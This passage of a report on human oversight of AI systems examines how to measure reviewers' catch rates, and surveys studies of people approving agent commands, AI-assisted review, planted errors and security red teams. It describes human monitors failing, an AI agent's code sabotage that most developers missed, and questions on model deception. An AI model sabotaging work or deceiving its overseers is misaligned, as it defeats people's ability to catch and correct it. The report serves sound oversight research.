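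A company can shorten the test in several ways, and most of them make the reviewers look better than they are.

| Way round | Likely error in the measured catch rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make one request in ten dangerous | Too high | Reviewers come to expect danger, and they also refuse more sound requests |
| Put one dangerous request in each 160-request shift | Too high, but by less | Danger is still 12.5 times as common as at the desk |
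| Make danger common but tell reviewers that it is rare | Too high | Reviewers can see that the description is wrong |
| Test at several rates and extend the trend down to 1 in 2,000 | Uncertain | The trend may steepen below the lowest rate tested |
| Recruit people from outside the desk | Either way | They know the database less well but may be fresher and keener |
| Hide dangerous requests in live work over many months | Slightly too high | The rate rises a little, and staff may learn that tests exist |

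How common targets seem affects both misses and false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports an experiment that imitated breast screening and added fake targets to make targets seem more common. Participants found more of the real targets, but their false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%.

A short test in which dangerous requests are common usually overstates the share that reviewers will catch in real work, so a failure can be decisive. If reviewers catch only 80% when one request in ten is dangerous, they are very unlikely to catch 95% when one in 2,000 is, and the company can withdraw the claim without a longer study. It learns less if they pass. For false alarms, a pass is more informative than a failure, because reviewers who refuse few sound requests when dangerous ones are common will probably refuse even fewer when they are rare.

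The company could also set a stricter target to allow for this error. In Boston, misses were two and a half times as frequent in the clinic as in the laboratory. If the same ratio held between the reviewers' daily work and a test with common failures, they could miss no more than 2% in the test, and showing that would take 149 catches in a row. The 2005 experiment gives a ratio of more than four, and a ratio of four would require 239. Neither ratio comes from people reviewing AI, so the stricter target is a precaution, and nobody has validated it as a correction.

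### Fixing the pass criterion beforehand

A test that allows no misses often fails good reviewers. The table shows how many dangerous requests a test needs if it allows more misses, with the same 5% limit on passing by luck. The last column shows how often reviewers who truly catch 99% of dangerous requests would pass a test of the 95% claim.

| Misses allowed | To show 90% | To show 95% | To show 99% | Chance that 99% reviewers pass the 95% test |
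|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 | 87% |

In a test with 59 requests, reviewers who miss only 1 in 100 would fail nearly half the time. Larger tests cost more, but good reviewers are less likely to fail them, so the company is less likely to discard a good safeguard.

The company has to choose its row before it sees any results. Suppose it plans for 59 requests, sees one miss, and then adds 34 more so that it can use the row for 93. With this approach, reviewers whose true catch rate is only 95% pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. If the company instead repeats the 59-request test until it gets a result with no misses, those reviewers have a 23% chance of passing within five attempts.

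The company should also decide in advance how to count reviewers who leave halfway through and requests that the screen displays incorrectly. The FDA lets manufacturers attribute an error to the test's artificial conditions if interviews with participants support that explanation. But it warns that having to explain many errors this way suggests the test was flawed and may need to be repeated under more realistic conditions.

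The criterion must also cover false alarms, which the desk limits to 1% of sound requests. In a study with 3,000 sound requests, the reviewers may refuse no more than 20, because 21 or fewer refusals would still be too likely if the true rate were 1%. This half of the claim is easier to test because a realistic study includes plenty of sound requests.

### When each reviewer sees several failures

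The formula assumes that results are independent. Few companies can find 59 reviewers and show each of them one dangerous request, so they give each reviewer several. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that some people are better than others at finding rare targets in visual searches. A reviewer who missed the first dangerous request is more likely to miss the next, so the results are not independent.

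Statisticians express this with a correlation, *r*, between two results from the same person. If *r* is 0, her first result tells you nothing about her second. If it is 1, she either catches everything or misses everything, and testing her four times is no better than testing her once. With *m* trials per person, the researchers divide the total number of trials by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

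Suppose 30 reviewers each face 4 dangerous requests, and the correlation between results from the same reviewer, *r*, is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 120 trials carry about as much information as 63 independent ones. If the reviewers catch every request, the company can claim a catch rate of about 95%, compared with the 97.5% that 120 independent trials would support.

| Reviewers | Dangerous requests each | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials (r = 0.3) | Catch rate supported if nobody misses any |
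|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 120 | 97.5% |
| 60 | 2 | 120 | 92 | 96.8% |
| 30 | 4 | 120 | 63 | 95.4% |
| 30 | 8 | 240 | 77 | 96.2% |
| 5 | 24 | 120 | 15 | 82.1% |

Doubling the trials for the same 30 reviewers adds little precision, because one reviewer's trials can never provide more information than 1/*r* independent trials, about 3.3 here. With one dangerous request per shift, testing 30 reviewers on 4 dangerous requests each takes 120 reviewer-days and 19,200 requests, about a sixth of the work of testing at the natural rate.

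The approval desk has only five reviewers, too few to support a claim about anyone the company might hire. The company can instead limit the claim to the five people who work there now. The study then tests everyone the claim covers, so it doesn't have to estimate from a sample how much reviewers differ. If each reviewer faces 12 dangerous requests and nobody misses one, the 60 trials support a 95% catch rate for the desk as a whole. The company would have to test again when somebody leaves, and a reviewer who meets a dangerous request on each of 12 shifts will soon start to expect them.

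Results are also correlated when several reviewers see the same request. In the earlier example of hard and easy requests, the correlation between two reviewers' results is about 0.56. If 30 reviewers each judged the same 4 requests, the 120 trials would provide only about as much information as 7 independent trials. Researchers should therefore write many different dangerous requests and spread them across the reviewers.

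The value of *r* has to come from earlier data or a pilot study, because a test in which nobody misses anything can't be used to estimate how much reviewers differ. The design effect is also an approximation that works less well when misses are very rare. A company that can't justify a value for *r* can still count each reviewer as a single trial, however many requests she judged, and score her as a failure if she missed any.

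### Why 15 users are enough for a medical device

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. This number comes from a 2003 study of 60 people using a piece of software. Random samples of 15 from that group found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. Samples of 30 found about 99% on average.

The number is meant for a different kind of test from the one a safety case needs. The FDA describes its validation test as mainly qualitative. Researchers watch people use the device, ask about their mistakes, and look for the part of the design that caused them. If three people start flushing an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient, the manufacturer needs to fix the screen that confused them, whether the true error rate is 10% or 30%. The guidance says that the test is not meant to measure how often an error occurs, and that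 the probability of such errors is very hard to determine.

If all 15 people succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%, at 95% confidence. At the approval desk, an 18% miss rate would let through 18 dangerous requests a year, while the safety case allows only 5.

The FDA kept this approach when it reissued the guidance in August 2026. *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Emergo by UL, describes this as the first revision since 2016 and the expectations for validation testing as essentially unchanged. Research Collective, another consultancy, lists new definitions, a shorter section on documentation and a deleted appendix, none of which affects the number of participants.

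A company with an approval desk can use both kinds of test, one after the other. A test of a draft screen with fifteen reviewers may show that none of them scrolls far enough to see the list of records, and interviews with them may explain why. After fixing the screen, the company can use its larger sample of dangerous requests to measure the catch rate of the finished desk, with reviewers who didn't take part in the earlier test.

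## What studies of people supervising AI have found

The approval desk's reviewers have to catch 95% of the dangerous requests that reach them. In 2026 several groups measured how often people catch AI failures, and most participants fell far short of that rate. Catch rates ranged from about 6% in one experiment to about two-thirds in another, and much of that spread probably comes from differences in how the researchers ran the tests.

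### One dangerous command in a working session

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes code and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask users to approve commands one at a time. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on its main subscription plans to "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each command and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes the experiment that supported the change.

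A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so nobody could learn from an earlier one. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 12% to 16% for the testers' refusal rate. The uncertainty is larger if the vendor used only a few different commands, since results on the same command are correlated. Anthropic does not say how many there were.

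Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this pattern, but each tester contributed only one result, so the comparison is between different people. Unless the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random, some of the drop could be because the testers who reached 50 prompts included more people who clicked through prompts quickly.

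The testers were also working on unfamiliar code in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Programmers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. Other features of the test probably helped the testers do better than they would at work. They knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real one might be subtle.

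Anthropic also commissioned the test, published the results and sells the product that performed better. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either side, so readers can't tell how many acceptable commands the check would have blocked to reach 89%. The developer Simon Willison pointed out that the check would still have let through the other 11%.

### How much the person adds to the check

A company might respond by keeping both safeguards. The person's contribution would then be her catch rate on the commands the check misses, which can be calculated from figures Anthropic published. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other counts can be found by subtraction.

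| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check missed 116 commands, and people caught 6 of them, or about 5%. The check alone stopped 89.0% of commands, and the two safeguards together stopped 943, or 89.6%. In process safety terms, people reduced the failures that got through by a factor of about 1.05, whereas a chemical plant typically credits an operator with a factor of ten.

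If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the check missed, and the joint rate would have been 90.5%. The pair caught about ten fewer commands than that because the testers tended to miss the same ones as the check. The larger problem was that the testers caught so few commands overall.

The calculation rests on only six catches, which is consistent with a true conditional catch rate of about 2% to 11%, although even 11% would raise the joint rate only to about 90%. The testers also reviewed ordinary prompts that no check had screened first. If a check sent them only the few commands it could not classify confidently, they might read each one more carefully, or they might assume that the check had already dealt with anything serious. The experiment did not test either possibility.

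Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to the production systems that customers depend on. That advice may be sound, since someone about to change a production system knows what is at stake, but the experiment provides no evidence for it.

### People who expected threats

The average player of a browser game did much better, catching about 66% of the threats. Players approve or deny an AI agent's commands under time pressure, knowing that some are attacks. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions.

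That is nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers, but the difference can't be attributed to the warning alone. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and people catch more targets when targets are common. Players also chose to take part, and one person could play many times and learn the commands. The game's creator describes it as a game rather than an academic study.

The players' catches came with false alarms. Players refused a harmless command that deletes old build files 45% of the time, and a harmless change to a company's internal settings 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while refusing no more than one safe command in five. Refusing one safe command in five at the approval desk would mean nearly 40,000 wrong refusals a year, while the desk's claim allows 2,000.

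Miss rates also varied with the kind of threat. Players missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands and 35% of those that accessed things outside the task, such as stored passwords. They missed the three commands that run a script by name 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of the same general kind. One of those three was the command players missed most often. These commands are dangerous because of what the script contains. The game displayed the script's contents in a log just above the prompt, but many players apparently didn't read it.

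A controlled study of people who don't write software also found a fairly high catch rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, and an AI model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

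The group with rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the unrequested actions its members faced (148 of 245 went ahead). That was 20 percentage points less than the people who reviewed every action and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer, which implies rates of about 60% and 54%. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but this did not lead to better decisions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 actions that went ahead.

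People approving one action at a time therefore did about as well as automated review in Yan's study and far worse in Anthropic's. The two studies covered different failures, though. No user wants a command that destroys their data, but some may welcome an action they didn't ask for, so some of the approvals that Yan counted as misses may have been deliberate.

### Defects that passed the tests

Reviewing finished work is harder than reading one command, because the fault could be anywhere in the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. On two tasks the agent's code was correct. On two it failed the automatic tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. On the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the tests but broke one of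 the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

In one task, the agent had to add up each member's charges and refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example wouldn't reveal this. A participant could find the error by reading the code or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should come to zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only 1 of 12 fixed code that wrongly merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. The researchers hadn't noticed this difference in their pilot. If they had used only one of these two tasks, they would have reported 75% or 8% instead of 39%.

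In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers to flag their own doubtful decisions for a second look.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where each failed attempt went wrong. In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect. In 5 they saw the evidence but misread it, and in 4 they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Participants did more than run the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but often they only re-ran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. Telling them to check more would probably have led to more checks of the same kind.

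Participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed a defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time went into making the fix, so the difference doesn't by itself show that slower reviewers catch more.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks of the session and 51% in the last three, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had done. One participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly in the second half. The improvement could come from that suspicion, practice or both.

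A visible failure seemed to make participants more attentive for a short time. When a silent defect came straight after a task with failing tests, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because the second group had only six people.

A short-lived boost explains these numbers less well than it first appears to. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same set of tasks. If the boost had merely faded, they should have returned to about that level, but 9% is far below it. The six people may have been weaker reviewers, or one correct answer may have reassured them more than usual. Either way, the study gives little support for using occasional visible failures to keep reviewers alert.

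The tasks were short, the defects were artificial, and several participants said the stakes felt low. Results were no better in *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), which used a longer and more realistic task. During about five hours of coding, 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect an AI agent's sabotage, and 56% of those who had a safety monitor still accepted the malicious code.

### When the AI advises the reviewer

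People might miss fewer failures with AI help. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* with 416 people recruited online. The 3,957 questions came from eight collections relevant to overseeing AI, including whether an agent's plan is unsafe and whether a model is being deceptive. At least three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

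Without help, the groups answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, about the same as the AI model Sonnet at 65.3%. But the groups were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, so people could in principle have corrected more than a third of its errors.

Other groups saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with short reasons. On the questions Sonnet got wrong by itself, they were right only 20.6% of the time. In another version, Gemini divided each question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about, and the groups' accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

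Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's, because people with help did better on the questions that the models already got right. A company that measured only overall accuracy would see no harm, although its reviewers had lost about two-fifths of their useful corrections. The same pattern appeared with detailed unsafe plans for an agent, where groups without help judged 89.7% correctly and groups with help judged 81% to 85% correctly. These rates were probably high because the raters had a plan in front of them and only had to judge it.

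Showing people several candidate answers didn't solve the problem. On questions about deception, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't simply deferring to it. The wrong answer may have come with more persuasive reasons.

The help may not have caused the drop from 36.7% to 20.6%. Shi and colleagues recruited the groups in separate rounds, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people at random. They also sorted the questions by the answer each model gave alone, which was not always the answer it gave people. On two of the eight collections of questions, including the largest, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it helped people, so its advice may have been worse than the answers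 it gave alone.

Shi and colleagues' first analysis also contained two mistakes that any company could repeat, both of which they corrected before calculating their results. On one collection of questions, the groups without help had about seven people per question, while those with help had about three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the help looked worse than it was. On another collection, the program that read the answers accepted only one format and silently discarded a quarter of the answers from people without help, which made the help look better than it was.

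Experiments with doctors make it more plausible that bad advice causes misses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Each radiologist saw both kinds of suggestion, so differences between radiologists can't explain the drop.

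### Doctors and an AI that gradually broke down

A backstop claim can also mean that a person will notice when the whole system has stopped working properly. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

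Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. There were only two possible answers and the AI was wrong on all of the last ten, so participants caught 58% of its errors there, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. On the first ten, participants did worse than the AI alone, so they were rejecting some of its correct advice as well as accepting some of its mistakes.

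Few realised that the system had failed. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 participants reported that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed less reliable advice.

Schlicker and colleagues also tested a common remedy. They randomly assigned half the participants to classify each recording before seeing the AI's advice, after which they could revise their answer. RobotCorp's rule that reviewers first read a code change without the agent's explanation is based on the same idea. Deciding first did not improve accuracy overall. On the last ten recordings, the participants who decided first got 52% right, and those who saw the advice first got 65%.

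Among the participants who decided first, accuracy before seeing the advice was about the same at the end as at the start, so they sometimes gave up a right answer after seeing the advice. Their confidence in their own answers fell as the AI got worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants blamed themselves for the growing disagreement with the AI because they had been told it was 96% accurate.

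The trial is a reason to test this remedy before crediting it, but it doesn't show that deciding first never works. The AI's reliability always fell in the same order, and in the last block the researchers paired each sound with an image from a different recording. The mismatch was meant as an extra clue that something was wrong, but it may have confused people instead. RobotCorp's rule also withholds the agent's explanation, whereas the doctors received only a one-word verdict.

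The trial suggests that a safety case needs separate evidence for the claim that people will catch single failures and the claim that they will notice a system-wide malfunction. Many of the 58% who rejected a wrong verdict never concluded that the AI was broken. A hospital can track the AI's results over thousands of patients and see a decline that no single doctor would notice, and Schlicker and colleagues recommend sharing responsibility in this way.

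### How much reviewers differ

Average performance can hide large differences between reviewers. In the browser game, 35% of players caught every threat while 7% approved every command. Carragher (2022) cites a study of passport officers, who compare faces with photographs for a living, in which accuracy at matching unfamiliar faces ranged from 57% to 95%. Their average was the same as that of untrained people.

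Police and other users of facial recognition often rely on a person to confirm the software's match. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgements of how similar two faces are with those of six facial recognition systems. Nearly 4,000 people also took a standard test of face recognition, according to *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (CU Boulder Today, 2026), an article from the University of Colorado, where Dobolyi works. The systems agreed most with the people who scored highest. Dobolyi argues that an organisation has to measure how good each reviewer is, just as it measures a model.

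This research did not test whether reviewers catch a system's wrong matches. The findings also raise a concern about choosing the best scorers, who may be right more often in general but still share some of the software's mistakes if they see faces much as it does. An organisation would have to test them on matches that the software got wrong. The University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, an account of the same work, adds that accuracy depends on the race of the viewer and of the face, so the test should include faces from the groups the reviewers will see.

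Skill at the task helped in several of the other studies. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, medical students and the least experienced doctors followed wrong advice most often. Experience made no difference in the heart-sound trial, but that trial was small and nearly half its participants had no professional experience.

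These differences between reviewers affect how large a test has to be, because they make two results from the same reviewer correlated. *Looks Fine to Me* allows a rough estimate of that correlation. Thirty-five participants had two usable results on silent defects, and 16 of them fixed one defect and missed the other. If all participants had been equally good, with a 40% chance of fixing each defect, about 17 would have done so. The correlation is therefore only about 0.05, well below the 0.3 in the earlier example of 30 reviewers. But two results per person on defects of very unequal difficulty can easily fail to reveal real differences, and the gap between beginners and advanced programmers suggests that this happened here. A company would need a pilot with its own reviewers to choose a value.

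### What explains the gaps between the studies

| Study | Participants | What they knew beforehand | Failures each person met | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Professional testers | That it was a coding study | 1 in a session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Programmers, from beginner to advanced | That the tests covered only basics | 2 silent and 2 visible in 6 tasks | 39% of the silent ones |
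| Shi and colleagues | Online raters, voting in groups | The question, and sometimes the AI's suggestions | Varied | 37% without AI help, 21% with Sonnet's |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Doctors and medical students | That the AI had been 96% accurate | 20 in 40 recordings | 58% in the last ten |
| Yan | People who don't write software | How to judge some practice examples | 7 in 18 actions | About 60% when approving each action |
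| scalex.dev | Players of a browser game | That some commands were attacks | About a third of commands | About 66% |

Participants who met more failures generally caught a larger share of them, as the prevalence effect would predict. But they also differed in skill, in the kind of failure they faced and in what they had heard, so the table can't separate the effect of prevalence from the effects of these other differences. Failures were far more common in all of these studies than at the approval desk, where 1 request in 2,000 is dangerous.

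A warning probably helps, but none of these studies measured how much, because none warned a random half of its participants. The closest evidence is the improvement between the two halves of *Looks Fine to Me*, which practice could also explain. Knowing about the danger in general seems to do little. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 201 developers, 73% had heard of a security or privacy problem involving AI agents, and they reported approving agents' actions no more carefully than the others. Among developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% said they often approve at least one kind of action without a close look. These habits are self-reported, so the true figures could be higher.

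What a result shows also depends on whether each person is tested once or many times. Anthropic's figure describes people who weren't expecting a dangerous command, which is close to the situation of reviewers approving commands at work, but it can't show whether a particular person is reliable. Studies that give each person many failures can measure individual reliability, though participants soon learn what to look for. A company could combine the two by giving many reviewers one failure each and then testing a smaller group repeatedly.

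The evidence that people respond to a visible sign of failure is stronger, because *Looks Fine to Me* showed the same participants both visible and silent defects, and they readily identified the ones that failed the tests. The design partly guaranteed this result, since nobody could move on until the tests passed. Displaying the danger is not enough by itself. Anthropic's test showed the dangerous commands in plain text in the prompt, and 86% of testers approved them. These still counted as silent failures because nothing distinguished the prompts from earlier ones. A reviewer needs a signal that interrupts her routine, and a company that relies on such a signal has to show that it appears for the failures that matter.

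Professional skill helps, but it doesn't make people reliable. Very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to resist a wrong suggestion, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when given one. Comparisons across studies are much weaker evidence about skill. People playing a game on a website caught more threats than Anthropic's professional testers did in another study, but this doesn't show that they are better reviewers.

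The studies also defined failure differently. Researchers decided beforehand which commands were dangerous, which actions were unrequested and which requirements were broken, but real requests are often less clear-cut. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers rated the risk of 125 actions by AI agents, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A company whose experts disagree that much will have to settle which requests count as dangerous before it can measure whether people miss them.

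## Seeded errors and red-team tests of reviewers

A company can also test its reviewers during normal work with seeded errors or a red team. Seeding known failures among the ordinary items measures a catch rate under real workload and fatigue, but only for kinds of failure somebody thought to include. A red team adapts to what gets past the reviewers, so it can find kinds of failure nobody had listed, but its results don't show how often reviewers miss failures in ordinary work.

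### False threats in airport X-ray images

Most airports seed errors during normal shifts using threat image projection, software that adds fake threats to the X-ray images screeners see. For cabin baggage, it adds a picture of a weapon or bomb at a random position in the image of a passenger's real bag. For hold baggage, it can show a complete image of a bag with a threat inside.

The screener has a limited time to respond. If she reports a threat that the software added, she sees a message that the image was false. If she clears the bag or runs out of time, she sees a message that she missed a threat. If she reports a threat where the software added nothing, she sees a message saying so, and staff know that the bag may hold a real weapon. She can find out whether a threat is false only by reporting it, so she gains nothing by guessing that it is a test.

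The software logs each false image and the screener's response. Airports use the logs for quality control, risk analysis and assessing individual screeners. A screener's score becomes reliable only after about 100 images, and only if the images are hard enough. In the UK, the people who supply the threats are separate from the companies that use them. The contractor QinetiQ manages the set of threat items, according to its paper *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. It also checks the quality of the image libraries that companies build from these items, on behalf of the aviation regulator and the transport ministry.

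Projection also changes the job it measures. It makes threats more common and gives screeners feedback they rarely get on real threats, and both should raise their catch rate. This is acceptable at an airport that projects images permanently, because its screeners always work under those conditions. But the scores provide no evidence about how well screeners catch threats unlike those in the image library, or about other parts of the checkpoint, such as hand searches.

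### Errors planted in journal papers

Researchers have also seeded errors into documents. For an experiment published in 2008, they added nine major and five minor errors to three papers on clinical trials and sent the papers to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, and on average they found between 2.58 and about 3 of the nine major errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter found one or none. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a similar trial at a general medical journal, in which 221 reviewers found two of eight planted weaknesses on average and 16% found none.

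The 2008 results also show how much reviewers differed. On the paper where they found 2.58 errors on average, the standard deviation was 1.9. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error. The extra spread implies a correlation of about 0.12 between two results from the same reviewer, or somewhat more if some errors were harder to find than others. That is between the 0.05 estimated from *Looks Fine to Me* and the 0.3 assumed in the earlier example of 30 reviewers.

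In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California released a preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, which extended the experiment to 15 language models. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors in the 2008 papers, according to Geekweek, a Polish technology site. The weakest model found more than half, while the human reviewers had found 27%. Because the models might have memorised the old papers, the team also tested them without internet access on 58 trials published in 2026, and the best result was 99%.

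The comparison is unfair to the human reviewers, as the team acknowledges. Nobody had asked them to list every error, so many may have stopped reading once they found a flaw serious enough to reject the paper. Some of today's standards for clinical trials also weren't in general use in 2008. Гоменюк (2026) explains in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that two AI models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, judged the reviews without knowing who had written them. They worked from a fixed answer key, but Anthropic makes both of them and the winning model, which is another reason for caution.

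The models also reported faults in 14% to 29% of cases where the team had planted nothing. Some of these faults may have been real, because the models' most common criticism of the unaltered papers, which came from leading journals, was that the conclusions went beyond the results. A tester who seeds errors therefore can't assume that the rest of the material is sound.

A company testing an approval desk can avoid the problem of reviewers who stop at the first flaw by putting only one failure in each seeded request. It should count how many of these requests reviewers refuse, because refusing a request prevents the harm.

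### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

In 2015 investigators posing as passengers tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through checkpoints at US airports. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News, in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, that the investigators succeeded in 95% of trials. CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015) gives the count as 67 of 70. The investigators worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, who is independent of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that runs the checkpoints. The official summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies* (2015), withholds the number of tests and the results, so the public count comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

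In *TSA* (Roth, 2015), his testimony to Congress, the inspector general said that auditors without special knowledge or training had done the testing at eight airports, under the government's auditing standards. Press reports described specialist "red teams" at dozens of airports, but his account is better evidence because his office ran the tests. It also makes the result more worrying, since people with no particular skill at smuggling got through.

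The 95% figure includes failures that were not the screeners' own. Roth said his office had tested the whole checkpoint in real conditions and found failures in the technology, the procedures and the people. In one case, according to the International Business Times, an alarm sounded but a screener then failed to find the fake explosive by hand.

Government Executive (2015) quotes TSA's head, Peter Neffenger, as saying that retraining officers would not be enough to solve the problem, noting that they had repeatedly shown the necessary knowledge and skill in their annual evaluations. This weakens annual evaluations as evidence for a human backstop claim, because screeners, like crews in a simulator, know that somebody is assessing them. According to Defense Daily, Roth told a House subcommittee that TSA's own covert tests had produced very similar results to the inspector general's.

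TSA was better at finding problems through covert tests than at fixing them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had advised TSA in 2008 to document the causes of failed tests. After the 2015 results, the department's secretary ordered a plan within 24 hours. But at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2019, a member cited GAO's finding that TSA had formally resolved none of the nine vulnerabilities that covert tests had identified since 2015. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) recommended deadlines, and the department then revised the process to include them and to assign an owner to each vulnerability. A company that tests its reviewers should decide before the first test who will be responsible for fixing the problems it finds, and by when.

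### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Red-team tests at nuclear plants are more open. The law requires the NRC to hold mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, at each plant at least once every three years. Each two-week inspection starts with table-top drills, in which the inspectors gather information about the plant's defences, followed by several simulated attacks. The plant's managers know about the attacks because they share responsibility for everyone's safety during them. The attackers try to reach and "destroy" a target set, a group of key safety components.

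The attackers follow the design basis threat, a written description of the enemy that the plant must be able to defeat. It serves the same purpose as the kind of adversary stated in RobotCorp's detection claim, because a test can only be passed or failed against an opponent of known strength.

The nuclear industry hires the mock attackers who test its guards, which creates a conflict of interest because plants would look better against a weak opponent. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* describes its remedy. Serving members of US special operations forces help the inspectors design the scenarios and evaluate the guards, and independently judge how well the attackers performed. The NRC also introduced equipment that simulates bullets with lasers, so that hits can be scored without hurting anybody.

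If the inspectors find a deficiency, they stay on site until the plant has put temporary protection in place. The NRC then reviews the plant's long-term plan and may issue a violation. It discusses violations in public only in general terms, because the details would help a real attacker.

An older NRC fact sheet says that the exercises "are not pass/fail inspections", but their outcomes are counted. Congressional Research Service (2012) reports 136 inspections through 2010, typically with three attacks each. A complete target set was lost in 10 of these roughly 400 attacks, or about 2.5%.

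### Why a red team's success rate is not a miss rate

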